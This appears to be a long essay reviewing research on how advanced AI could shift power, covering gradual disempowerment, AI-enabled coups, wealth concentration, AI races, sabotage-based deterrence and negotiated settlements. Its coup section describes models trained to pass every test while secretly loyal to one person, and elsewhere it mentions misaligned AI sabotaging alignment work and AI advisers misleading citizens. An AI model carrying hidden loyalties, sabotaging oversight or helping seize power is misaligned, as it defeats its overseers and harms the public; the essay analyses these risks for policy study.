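For example, suppose a country collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 from wages and workers' spending and 20 from company profits. If better schools raise workers' incomes by 1%, the government gains 0.8 units, while a 1% rise in profits brings in only 0.2. Even a finance minister who cares only about revenue therefore has a reason to pay for schools and clinics.

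Then AI companies replace most of the workers. Revenue doubles to 200 units, with 190 from the AI companies and 10 from everyone else. A 1% rise in people's incomes now adds 0.1 units of revenue, while a 1% rise in AI profits adds 1.9. The country can afford better schools than ever, but the minister gains far more revenue by giving land and electricity to data centres than by improving schools.

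Voters can still demand schools, and for a while they would probably get them, along with generous benefits. But they can no longer pressure the government by going on strike. The AI companies can threaten to move abroad and can spend part of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Ministers ask AI systems to draft laws and advise on them, because the advice is good and rival governments do the same. Each step makes sense to the people who take it. Some years later, elections still take place, but a government that wanted to put people first would need the consent of the companies that fund it and the help of AI systems it doesn't fully understand.

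At this point, the companies' owners hold much of the power. AI systems would end up with it only if the owners lost control as well. That could happen if owners who insisted on understanding every decision kept losing business to owners who let AI systems decide.

Culture might not correct the problem. In the past, a way of life that left people dead or unable to work usually lost out to others. If machines did all the work, a society could hold beliefs that were very bad for people and still prosper economically.

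### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people barely react in accounts where AI systems end up holding power. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, and many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička expects people who depend on the AI industry to defend it and those who lose out to oppose it, possibly violently.

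People might also react before AI does most of the damage. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when society's response to the expected arrival of superhuman AI becomes strong enough to redirect the technology. When and how this happens could vary around the world. The European Union, for instance, may cushion job losses better than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control the rollout and what people hear about it.

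This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep power. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on mechanisation, and Jedlička accepts that suppressing an upheaval might entrench the existing order. Timing would probably matter most. In the made-up country, a general strike could change policy while workers paid 80% of taxes, but not once their share had fallen to 5%. Jedlička also accepts that events might follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest broke out, and that it could then be too late. Nor does he rule out that AI systems might separately try to take over.

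Greenblatt, who ranked plans for dealing with misalignment, replies that if AI is aligned, everyone who owns something could have a cheap and very capable AI representative to protect their interests. He relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategies would help others gain influence. They could then keep about the same share of wealth and influence they started with, even without coordinating, provided they saved enough of their income. Greenblatt accepts that states might gain power relative to citizens and that rapid industrial growth might wreck the natural environment, but he expects humans to survive and stay in control.

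A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper replied that competition takes place on too many levels for this to be safe. A government might deploy an AI system while its factions fought over whether the system should put world peace or national interests first. The system could end up with muddled instructions that mostly served the growth of one power structure at everyone else's expense. Greenblatt agreed that aligning AI to a bad target because of infighting could be catastrophic. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an AI system counts as aligned when it perfectly follows instructions that are a bad compromise and serve hardly anybody.

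In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of Forethought asks how the last few powerful people would lose control. If AI systems can't own anything, the income from their work goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies might push wages down to the cost of running an AI system, and governments could tax anything above that. The main AI powers and companies have only dozens of leaders. Davidson thinks that honest superintelligent advisers would warn these leaders if they were about to lose power, and that so few people could probably agree to prevent it. He guesses that if developers solve alignment, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

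He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long enough. Developers would assign millions of AI systems to work on alignment. These systems would either make progress or be so misaligned that they sabotaged the work, in which case the ordinary takeover argument would apply. Because the decline would be gradual, people would also have time to study it and respond.

Davidson tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several countries. People who let slightly misaligned systems do as they like get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that an AI's projects are as worthwhile as anyone else's. People who object use AI less and fall behind. The scenario doesn't require deception about the facts, because many people would prefer an AI that played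 down the long-term risks.

That story works only if a large part of the population stops wanting control. Without such a change, Davidson's objection seems stronger than the paper's case that every human would lose power. But even if he and Greenblatt are right, people who own nothing might still have little protection. In the made-up country, the owners and ministers might keep their power with the help of aligned AI, while most other citizens lost theirs to this group.

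## The view that a small group will end up holding power

AI systems that followed every instruction would add to the power of whoever instructed them, even though they would not take power for themselves. A few people might use such systems to take over a government. They might also come to own the machines that produce nearly everything, which would leave everyone else little to bargain with.

### How AI could make coups easier

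*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. One reason is that plotters need many people to help them or stand aside. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could deploy AI that is openly loyal to them, someone could build AI with hidden loyalties, or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself.

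Soldiers and officials usually owe obedience to an office, and only within the law. When a president loses an election, the army starts obeying the successor. An AI system has to get this distinction from its training or instructions. If these name the president personally, the system might keep obeying that person after the term ends. Anyone who can inspect the instructions can at least see such loyalty, so a court or legislature could object before the armed forces came to rely on the system.

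A plotter wouldn't need to hold public office to take power using AI with hidden loyalties. An executive at an AI company, or a foreign spy with access to its computers, could train a model to pass every test while secretly serving one person. If the company used that model to help build the next one, the loyalty could carry over. The army might eventually buy a later model that had inherited the loyalty and that nobody outside the plot had reason to distrust. Outsiders with weaker AI might fail to find the loyalty even if they looked for it.

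Exclusive access matters because large projects normally involve many people who can ask what the work is for. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. If a handful of people had AI far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design, they could attempt something on that scale without hiring anyone. They might break into military AI systems and switch them off while the officials who should stop them had only older models.

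Hadshar also thinks that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview published by Zershaaneh Qureshi, she doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries, at human speed, would automatically constrain people with vast AI workforces. For example, a court that takes six months to hear a case can't do much about a project that has moved on within a week.

An invented example from 80,000 Hours shows how a small group might end up holding power. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. Afraid of China, the US government puts all American AI development under a council, where Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the computer systems and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies bring in most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex 60% of the computing power for American AI, but the council's models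 forecast economic collapse and a Chinese lead if he does, and the attempt to block it fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger is good for the country. By 2035, Apex's executives have no need to seize the council openly, though they could.

### Safeguards, and who controls them

Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Developers would test it for hidden loyalties, and strict information security would limit what even senior executives could do to a model. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government would oversee it. Someone planning a coup would then have to win over or deceive several independent organisations, which would restore some of the protection that a large human army provides.

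A safeguard against one group can help another. For example, closer government supervision of AI companies makes a coup by executives harder, but it also gives officials more control over the technology. People with the authority to adopt safeguards can often also remove them. But most powerful people would lose their position if somebody else seized control, so they have selfish reasons to support safeguards while they are still unsure who would benefit from a coup.

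Coups might also stay difficult for technical reasons. If automating AI research only speeds it up a little, competitors could keep up, and no group would have exclusive access to the most capable systems for long. Plotters might also hesitate if they thought their AI was misaligned and could turn on them. A commenter on Forethought's study argues that anyone who attempted a coup with AI would make an AI takeover much easier, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily have other people control it at the same time. The plotters might therefore remove the government and then lose power to the AI.

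Taking over one country would also not be enough to decide the world's future, unless that country could outgrow or overpower all the others.

### What happens to wages when machines can do every job

Apex had influence partly because the government depended on its money. The economic argument starts from how a country's income is split between labour's share, which goes to wages, and capital's share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. Economists call these factor shares because labour and capital are factors of production.

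Suppose a country has an income of 100 units, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to the owners of machines. Robots and AI then become able to do every job, and the owners keep building more of them. To be generous to the workers, assume their total wages never fall.

| Stage | Wages | Income from machines | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After the first expansion | 60 | 540 | 10% |
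| After the second expansion | 60 | 5,940 | 1% |

The workers can buy as much as before, but the income of someone who owns a tenth of the machines rises from 4 units to 594. In practice, wages might well fall, because few employers would pay a person more than it would cost to have a robot do the same work.

In the past, machines have not shifted most income to their owners. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, uses hammers to explain why. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so when owners buy more tools, each extra tool earns less and workers become more valuable. Capital's share of income in rich countries has therefore stayed between about 20% and 40%. If robots could swing the hammers, adding tools would no longer have these effects.

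A good deal depends on whether AI can do every essential task or only most of them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the two cases in a simple model of production. If some essential tasks still need people, workers move into those tasks, where they are scarce and well paid. Inequality rises for a while and then falls back towards its level before AI. If AI can do everything essential, labour's share of income falls to zero. So a country could automate nearly all of today's jobs and still have highly paid workers, if the economy couldn't grow without the remaining jobs.

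Under full automation, the share of income that goes to AI software also falls to zero in the long run. Software is easy to copy, while someone has to build the chips and robots it runs on, so nearly all income ends up with the owners of that hardware. A company whose main asset was a clever AI model would do badly. But this result assumes that payments roughly follow what each factor contributes to production. A company that kept the best AI to itself might charge far more, or use it to acquire the hardware.

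### Why today's owners might keep their advantage

Money is currently a poor substitute for talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful. Newcomers can beat rich incumbents because the best people are hard to identify and often care about something other than pay. But if AI could do an engineer's work, anyone with enough computing power could run thousands of copies of it. Investors could also fund hundreds of new companies with AI founders. A talented person who started without money would then have few ways to catch up.

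Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to keep widening. The rich save more of their income and tend to earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. Those companies' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to about 19% now. Heirs have often shrunk fortunes by overspending, but trusts can already prevent that, and AI could make them stricter. Poor countries would fall behind as well, because their catching up has mostly depended on putting underused workers to better use.

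Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. With full automation, Trammell and Patel think the coefficient could settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns.

This argument gives more reason to expect a rich class than a small group in charge. Many people own some capital through pension funds or homes, and 58% of Americans owned stocks in 2022. That would protect many of them from poverty. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorer half hold roughly half of their wealth in housing. A modest house in Kansas City, for example, doesn't help produce chips or robots. Small shareholders also have little say in how companies behave,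 so they might get a comfortable income from AI without any influence over it.

### Whether states could spread the gains

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) highlights Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a progressive global tax on capital will then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. A tax could raise a lot of money. In the example above, a 25% tax on income from machines would eventually bring in 1,485 units, almost 15 times what the country earned at the start.

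Trammell and Patel expect democracies to find redistribution easier once machines do the work. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for effort, and voters tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. But owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all returns into the other. If returns are 5% a year, the second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about a decade. If they are 100% a year, this takes no more than one year. Fast growth would make taxation more valuable, but also easier to escape unless governments acted together.

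The choice of policy also affects who has power. Growiec and colleagues compare a universal basic income, in which the state pays everyone a regular sum, with "universal basic capital", in which everyone gets a share of the capital. A fixed basic income would soon be trivial in a fast-growing economy, so the state would have to link it to the income from capital. Both policies can then reduce income inequality by similar amounts. But under a basic income a few people still own the machines, and they have reason to lobby for smaller payments. Universal basic capital makes ownership more equal, as long as people can't sell or accumulate their shares. A tax on the use of AI models would help least in the long run, because the income it taxes shrinks to almost nothing as a share of the economy.

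All this assumes that the public can still influence the state after losing its economic leverage. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could have leverage through their ability to cause damage, as AI makes dangerous weapons easier to build. They hope society could give people enough of this power to be heard, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. That seems a weak foundation for democracy. Any government would have good reason to keep such weapons from the public, since terrorists could use them too.

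### Whether present ownership would survive

*On Owning Galaxies*, a forum post, disputes the assumption that today's shareholders will still own anything valuable after superintelligence arrives. Property rights last only as long as someone powerful enforces them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. A chief executive who personally controlled a superintelligence would be very unlikely to resign just because the board had the legal right to demand it. Several AI systems might respect one another's property to avoid fighting, but they would not need to include people. Even an AI that cared about everyone might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

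Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied under the post. He agrees that people would get nothing if AI was misaligned, and defends the survival of property as only one of many possibilities. AI companies already train models to follow a specification, a document that tells them, among other things, to serve users and obey national law. If that method kept working, he argues, the first superintelligent systems would support existing institutions by default. The people in charge would mostly be rich and attached to the present order, and events would move too fast for anyone to replace it.

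Alexander also doubts that a chief executive could secretly rewrite the specification. The executive would have to replace the alignment team with loyal and extremely competent people, then retrain every important model over several months without anyone reporting it. He compares this to a hospital boss trying to get staff to poison patients the boss dislikes. One commenter objects that a company as a whole could do what its chief executive can't do alone, and another objects that leaders can gradually fill key posts with allies.

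Alexander's reply is more convincing for a company where people do the alignment work than for one where AI does most of it, because a plotter would have far fewer colleagues to persuade in the second. He thinks that scenario requires implausible assumptions about who would have permission to do what. If he is right, whether shareholders keep their property depends partly on the internal security rules that Forethought recommends to prevent coups.

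History gives some reason to expect property rights to survive. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the podcast's host summarizes Assadi's view that property rights are a stable way to coordinate. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi observes that even governments that set out to abolish private property usually came to accept it. China combines state ownership with vigorous capitalism, and the Soviet Union allowed some property after its first years.

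The Soviet government did not give the estates and factories it had seized back to their former owners. Property can survive as an institution even if the present owners lose everything. Communist governments also had a practical reason to compromise on private property, because they needed farmers and traders to produce food and goods. Full automation would remove that reason. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel's own proposal, a heavy tax on wealth, would be a mild failure to respect private property.

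People could keep their wealth and still lose power. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, people with the right investments become billionaires or trillionaires, but they all rank below the few who control the AI. If that is right, wealth matters mainly as a way to join that small group, or as something the group lets others keep.

### Why careful rulers still score low on deliberateness

Forethought describes how the governing board of an AI project could end up in charge of the world without planning to. The project has to decide whose instructions its superintelligence will follow. The obvious solution is to write a set of principles and let the board decide when they are unclear or need changing. If the superintelligence then becomes powerful enough to control the world, so does the board. Even if its members were thoughtful, meant well and discussed every decision for weeks, the rest of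 the world would not have chosen them for this job and could not remove them.

Fewer people in charge might also mean less reflection. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. When many people share power, some are likely to question the prevailing view and try living differently, whereas a small group could impose what it already believes. If its members cared about getting things right, they might reflect more than people in a competitive world would, but they would still draw on a narrow range of experience.

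Asking the public to approve the result later would not necessarily help, because people who relied on AI advisers built by the winners, as in the Apex example, could vote for it without ever hearing a good case against it.

Nobody has to plan the economic route. A family's position for generations might depend on whether it owned shares or rented a flat when machines became able to do every job. As with the firms in "Big AI", this concentration of wealth would become a seizure of power only if the owners used it to stop everyone else from taxing or outvoting them.

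## The view that power will stay divided among competitors

A company or government can take over only if nobody else is strong enough to stop it. If several of them had AI of similar quality, each could check the others, and power might stay divided for a long time. Some people think this outcome is more likely and less dangerous than a single winner.

### Why nobody might get far enough ahead

In most takeover stories, an intelligence explosion turns a small lead into a huge one. Whether that could happen depends partly on how long the lead is compared with the time needed to build a better model. If training a new model takes three to six months, a company that is three months ahead can finish at most one extra generation before its rivals reach the point where it started. Even if an AI came up with an improvement in an afternoon, the company might still have to wait for the next training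 run to use it.

Progress may also get harder. Under today's scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data, developers have to multiply their resources each time to get the same improvement. Chips, power plants and data centres take months or years to build, even with a very capable designer. If these limits slow the leader more than its followers, the gap between them will close.

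One developer could still gain a runaway lead. Developers can improve the software around a model in days, without retraining it. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up markedly also suggests that help from AI can outweigh diminishing returns for a while.

Even a company with much better AI would have to turn it into power before the others caught up. Winning elections takes years, and buying most of the world's chips takes a great deal of money. Hacking into rivals' computers and ruining their training runs would be faster, so a lot depends on whether defenders with slightly weaker AI could keep the attackers out.

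A head start might also grow without any decisive moment, because a larger economy has more to invest. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, the biggest empire can beat computer opponents this way. Human opponents usually notice and ally against the leader, and the game often settles into two alliances of about equal strength. An AI power that could defeat any single rival might also lose to three of them together. But real states find it harder to form alliances than players do, and they want things other than beating the leader. Alliances would probably work better against a rival that pulled ahead over ten years than against one that did so in six months.

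### What division could protect

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post connected with the Foresight Institute, which funds decentralised technology, lists dangers of putting one organisation in charge of advanced AI. That organisation might permanently impose values that much of the world rejects. Ruthless people would have a strong incentive to fight for control of it, and one accident or successful hack could affect everyone. If power were divided, each holder could follow its own values, and if one made a terrible mistake, the others might survive to learn from it.

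Divided power could also give developers more than one chance to get alignment right. Researchers in 2015 didn't know what today's AI models would look like, so they could hardly have worked out in advance how to make them behave. They found methods that worked reasonably well by trying things on earlier models. If the first very powerful AI can't dominate everyone else, developers can keep learning this way. One misaligned system would then be like a criminal in a mostly law-abiding society, dangerous but outnumbered. This comparison fails if attack is much easier than defence, because a single AI that could design a pandemic could do catastrophic harm even if it were outnumbered.

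The post also suggests that AI could make cooperation easier. People's AI assistants might find trading partners, negotiate terms and check that both sides kept their promises. Programs that could read each other's code might even cooperate where people wouldn't trust each other. But these benefits depend on shared rules and institutions, which competition alone may not produce. The post acknowledges that in a divided world, biological and cyber weapons could spread widely and there could be repeated takeover attempts.

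Someone who fears a single winner has a reason to race even with no hope of winning, because staying close behind gives the leader less time to take over. But more racing may make a catastrophe more likely.

### How competition can crowd out safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies dividing limited resources between speed, which improves a company's chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

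An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two firms each have 10 units of resources. A careful firm spends 2 on speed and 8 on safety, and if it wins, its AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A fast firm spends 8 on speed and 2 on safety, and if it wins, its AGI has a 30% chance of causing one. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on speed. If there is no catastrophe, the winner earns 100 and the other firm earns nothing. If there is a catastrophe, both firms lose 50, whoever caused it.

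| Firm A | Firm B | Risk of catastrophe | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 10% | 40 | 40 |
| Fast | Careful | 26% | 43 | 5 |
| Careful | Fast | 26% | 5 | 43 |
| Fast | Fast | 30% | 20 | 20 |

If A and B are both careful, A has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AGI has a 90% chance of being safe. That gives A 45 on average, minus 5 for the 10% chance that the AGI is unsafe and A loses 50, for a total of 40. A does better by going fast whether B is careful (43 instead of 40) or fast (20 instead of 5). The same is true for B, so both go fast and each gets 20 on average, half of what it would get if both were careful.

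Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same total resources among more firms speeds up development and raises the risk of catastrophe. One explanation is that a firm with a single equal rival is responsible for half the risk it faces, while a firm with nine equal rivals is responsible for only a tenth, so its own caution does little to protect it.

Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the winner should expect a loss from building AGI. If extra competitors raised the risk in the example to 70%, the winner would have a 30% chance of earning 100 and a 70% chance of losing 50, for an average loss of 5. Everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI. But each firm stays in the race because, if it dropped out while others carried on, it would still face the 70% risk with no chance of the prize, and would lose 35 on average.

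In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, the three economists suggest that this could explain why some AI leaders warn about catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that slows everyone down means no one falls behind by being careful.

Limiting computing power doesn't always reduce the risk in this model. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk when there are few firms, because they can put more into both safety and speed, but raises it when there are more firms than the critical number. The model supports having fewer competitors in some circumstances, along with binding promises to go slowly and a cautious public project. But it covers only catastrophe, not what a company might do to a government once it had no serious rivals, so someone worried about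 coups could accept the whole argument and still want more firms.

Economists also disagree about whether additional competitors make things worse. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses players who compete by doing something unsafe, which threatens them all if it goes past an unknown limit. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. Both models suggest that a second competitor is dangerous, but they differ on the effect of adding more.

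It is also unclear how well fear of a shared disaster restrains the firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. The threat of a bigger disaster doesn't deter them, because they would suffer it even if a rival caused it. Well-designed legal liability could deter them, because a firm that deployed unsafe AI would itself pay an extra cost.

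*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is a little more hopeful. It considers two firms whose AI can advance beyond what safety research can handle. If the firms are equally advanced and only slightly past the safe limit, both can choose to pause until safety research catches up, but if they are too far past it, they race. Faster safety research alone doesn't rule out a race, even if safety advances almost as quickly as AI can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that pausing is harder to sustain when firms can hide how capable their AI is.

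All these results depend on how large the firms think the risk is. An executive who thinks it is 1% will race for ordinary commercial reasons, whatever the true figure is.

### Can people who care about more than growth keep up?

Competition might continue long after everyone has AGI, and small differences in growth would then compound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two groups start with equal resources and each earns 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its income on art, leisure and looking after people, so it grows by 9% a year. The second group's share of the total falls from 50% to 29% after a century and to about 1% after five centuries, without anyone attacking it.

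Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, distinguishes an ordinary arms race from competition with "locusts", his word for possible competitors that simply want to grow and consume as fast as possible. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so an agreement could help them both. Locusts might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Others couldn't bargain with them to stop the waste, because locusts don't want to save the resources for anything else.

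This is a problem for the strategy-stealing assumption, which Greenblatt relied on in his reply about gradual disempowerment. People can copy a rival's investments, but they can't use up all their resources competing and also keep some to enjoy. They might also be at a disadvantage if they refuse to lie or exploit anyone, have to protect fragile human bodies, or stop to think before acting.

Although its share shrinks, the more generous group in the example is still more than 5,000 times as rich after a century as when it started. The smaller share matters mainly if the other group can take what it has. One commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, because targets are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach. On that view, letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's value. The commenter admits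 that large structures in space might be easy to hit, and that locusts could destroy much more if they could set off destructive chain reactions. Nobody has experience of war between stars, so the 80% estimate is little more than a guess.

Carlsmith acknowledges that he chose the locust as the most troublesome competitor imaginable, and that real competition may never produce one. He still expects some pressure in that direction, because anyone who starts to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage.

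An audience member suggested that AI would be more like a market, where companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people according to how much they can pay. That is a serious limitation if most people end up owning very little, as the economic argument in the previous section implies.

Carlsmith is less certain that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, they might be conscious. But he thinks the risk is serious enough that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with the locusts' values. Somebody would need the power to enforce the ban, and might abuse it.

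The need for enforcement could arise much sooner. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that once people have lost their leverage over AI, they will stay better off with it only while someone reliably penalises misaligned versions. In a divided world, each power would have to penalise its own misaligned systems while worrying that a less scrupulous rival would gain by not doing so.

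### When the competitors are states

Unlike firms, which go out of business when they lose a race, states may go to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a country racing to superintelligence could be overtaken by its rival, start a war or lose control of the AI.

War could start through miscalculation. Governments can count missiles, but they can't easily measure how good another country's AI is, so each side might expect to win. Faster weapons would leave less time to think in a crisis, and a country that feared a sudden attack might let AI decide when to launch nuclear missiles. The Soviet "dead hand" system already automated part of that decision. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory.

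Some people think that fear of misaligned AI is a reason to race. In 2024, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would allow the United States to slow down at the crucial moment to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would use its lead for safety. They add that an American monopoly might help someone become a dictator in the United States.

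They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They think its statements and behaviour don't clearly point to a race, and that much of the talk of one comes from the United States, including from technology companies that want favourable policies. China's public conduct is only moderate evidence, since a government racing in secret might act the same way. But if they are right, Americans could start a race by insisting that one already exists.

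Even rivals have some reason to help each other with safety, because neither gains if the other loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without permission. Rivals would have the same reason to share alignment methods, although methods that make AI more obedient might also make it more useful to an army.

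### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Rivals might also keep power divided by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that any great power would try to stop another from building an AI that could dominate it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such a conflict could escalate. A country might begin by launching cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a rival's model, and in extreme cases might destroy data centres or chip factories. It might never need to do any of this if the rival held back out of fear.

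The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because they expect a devastating reply. Under AI deterrence, a country would instead attack before its rival finished the project, in order to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to prevent Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully automated AI research.

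*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, breaks the deterrence argument into three claims about a case where the United States leads. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone had superintelligence. If China expected that, he gives a 60% chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. These are personal estimates, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step seems likely.

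Countries would find it hard to know when to attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually, and a country could add computing power in steps that each looked too small to justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can also deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would lead it to use nuclear weapons, and other countries seem unwilling to test the threshold.

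That answer doesn't help if a rival can't see what is happening. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, points out that deterrence requires a stage of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. Automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, which would give spies and saboteurs more time.

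Researchers at RAND have also asked why the threat would deter anyone. A country would lose its project whether it gave it up or a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined country would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a good argument that sabotage could delay a race, but a weaker one for stable deterrence, because the two sides might keep attacking and repairing data centres for years, with a chance of nuclear war each time one of them escalated.

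Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt the whole comparison with nuclear deterrence. They also question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage when the US and China are probably only months apart. If leads stay that short, power might remain divided even without sabotage, since a country that expects to catch up has little reason to risk a war.

Making sabotage easier would also have a drawback. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want AI companies to avoid the strictest security, so that rivals could see what they were doing and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. That would weaken the protection against hidden loyalties that Forethought recommends, because plotters might also get into a data centre that Chinese saboteurs could enter.

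Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect countries to rely on sabotage forever. They hope it would work for some years and give governments a reason to accept inspections of each other's data centres, which few would otherwise welcome. Delaney agrees that inspections would be crucial, because a country that couldn't tell whether its rival was cheating would be tempted to cheat first.

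## The view that rivals should negotiate a settlement

Governments that can sabotage each other's AI projects could each agree to stop racing in return for a guaranteed share of what advanced AI produces. People who favour a negotiated settlement think both sides would usually do better this way than by fighting, even if each had a good chance of winning.

### Why a sure share can beat a gamble

Suppose two powers each have a 50% chance of winning everything, and the loser gets nothing. They could avoid the contest by agreeing to take half each. Whether that is the better choice depends on how much they value the second half compared with the first.

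For most purposes, the first half of the available resources is worth more to a power than the second half. A country with plenty of food, energy and medicine gains less from another trillion dollars than a poor one does. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. If utility is the square root of a power's share, winning everything is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a sure half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. An even chance of winning everything or losing is worth only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so each power should accept any guaranteed share above a quarter, because √0.25 is also 0.5.

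If utility is linear, so that each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, a guaranteed half of the resources and an even chance of winning all of them are both worth 0.5. Neither power has a reason to prefer the deal until it counts what fighting would destroy. If fighting destroys a tenth of the resources on average, the gamble is worth 0.45, and both should take the deal.

Powers with unequal chances of winning can also gain from a deal, though a power that is likely enough to win will want more than half. If each power's utility is the square root of its share, a power with an 80% chance of winning should accept any share above 64%, and its rival should accept any share above 4%.

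Bargaining fails if both sides are too optimistic. If each believed it had a 75% chance of winning, each would insist on more than 56% of the total, and no division could satisfy both. Bargaining also fails if one side wants total victory so much that half of everything seems hardly better than nothing.

### Why some deals have to come early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only before an intelligence explosion reveals the winner. A power that already knows it will win has no selfish reason to share.

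In its main example, the US and China each control 10 units of resources. The winner of a contest would end up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. Both value resources by order of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. For each country, a 50% chance of winning is therefore worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, far less than the 5,000 it would get from an even split.

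The benefit shrinks as one side pulls ahead. In this example, both sides prefer an even split to the gamble if each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. If the weaker side's chance is lower, the stronger side would hold out for more than half.

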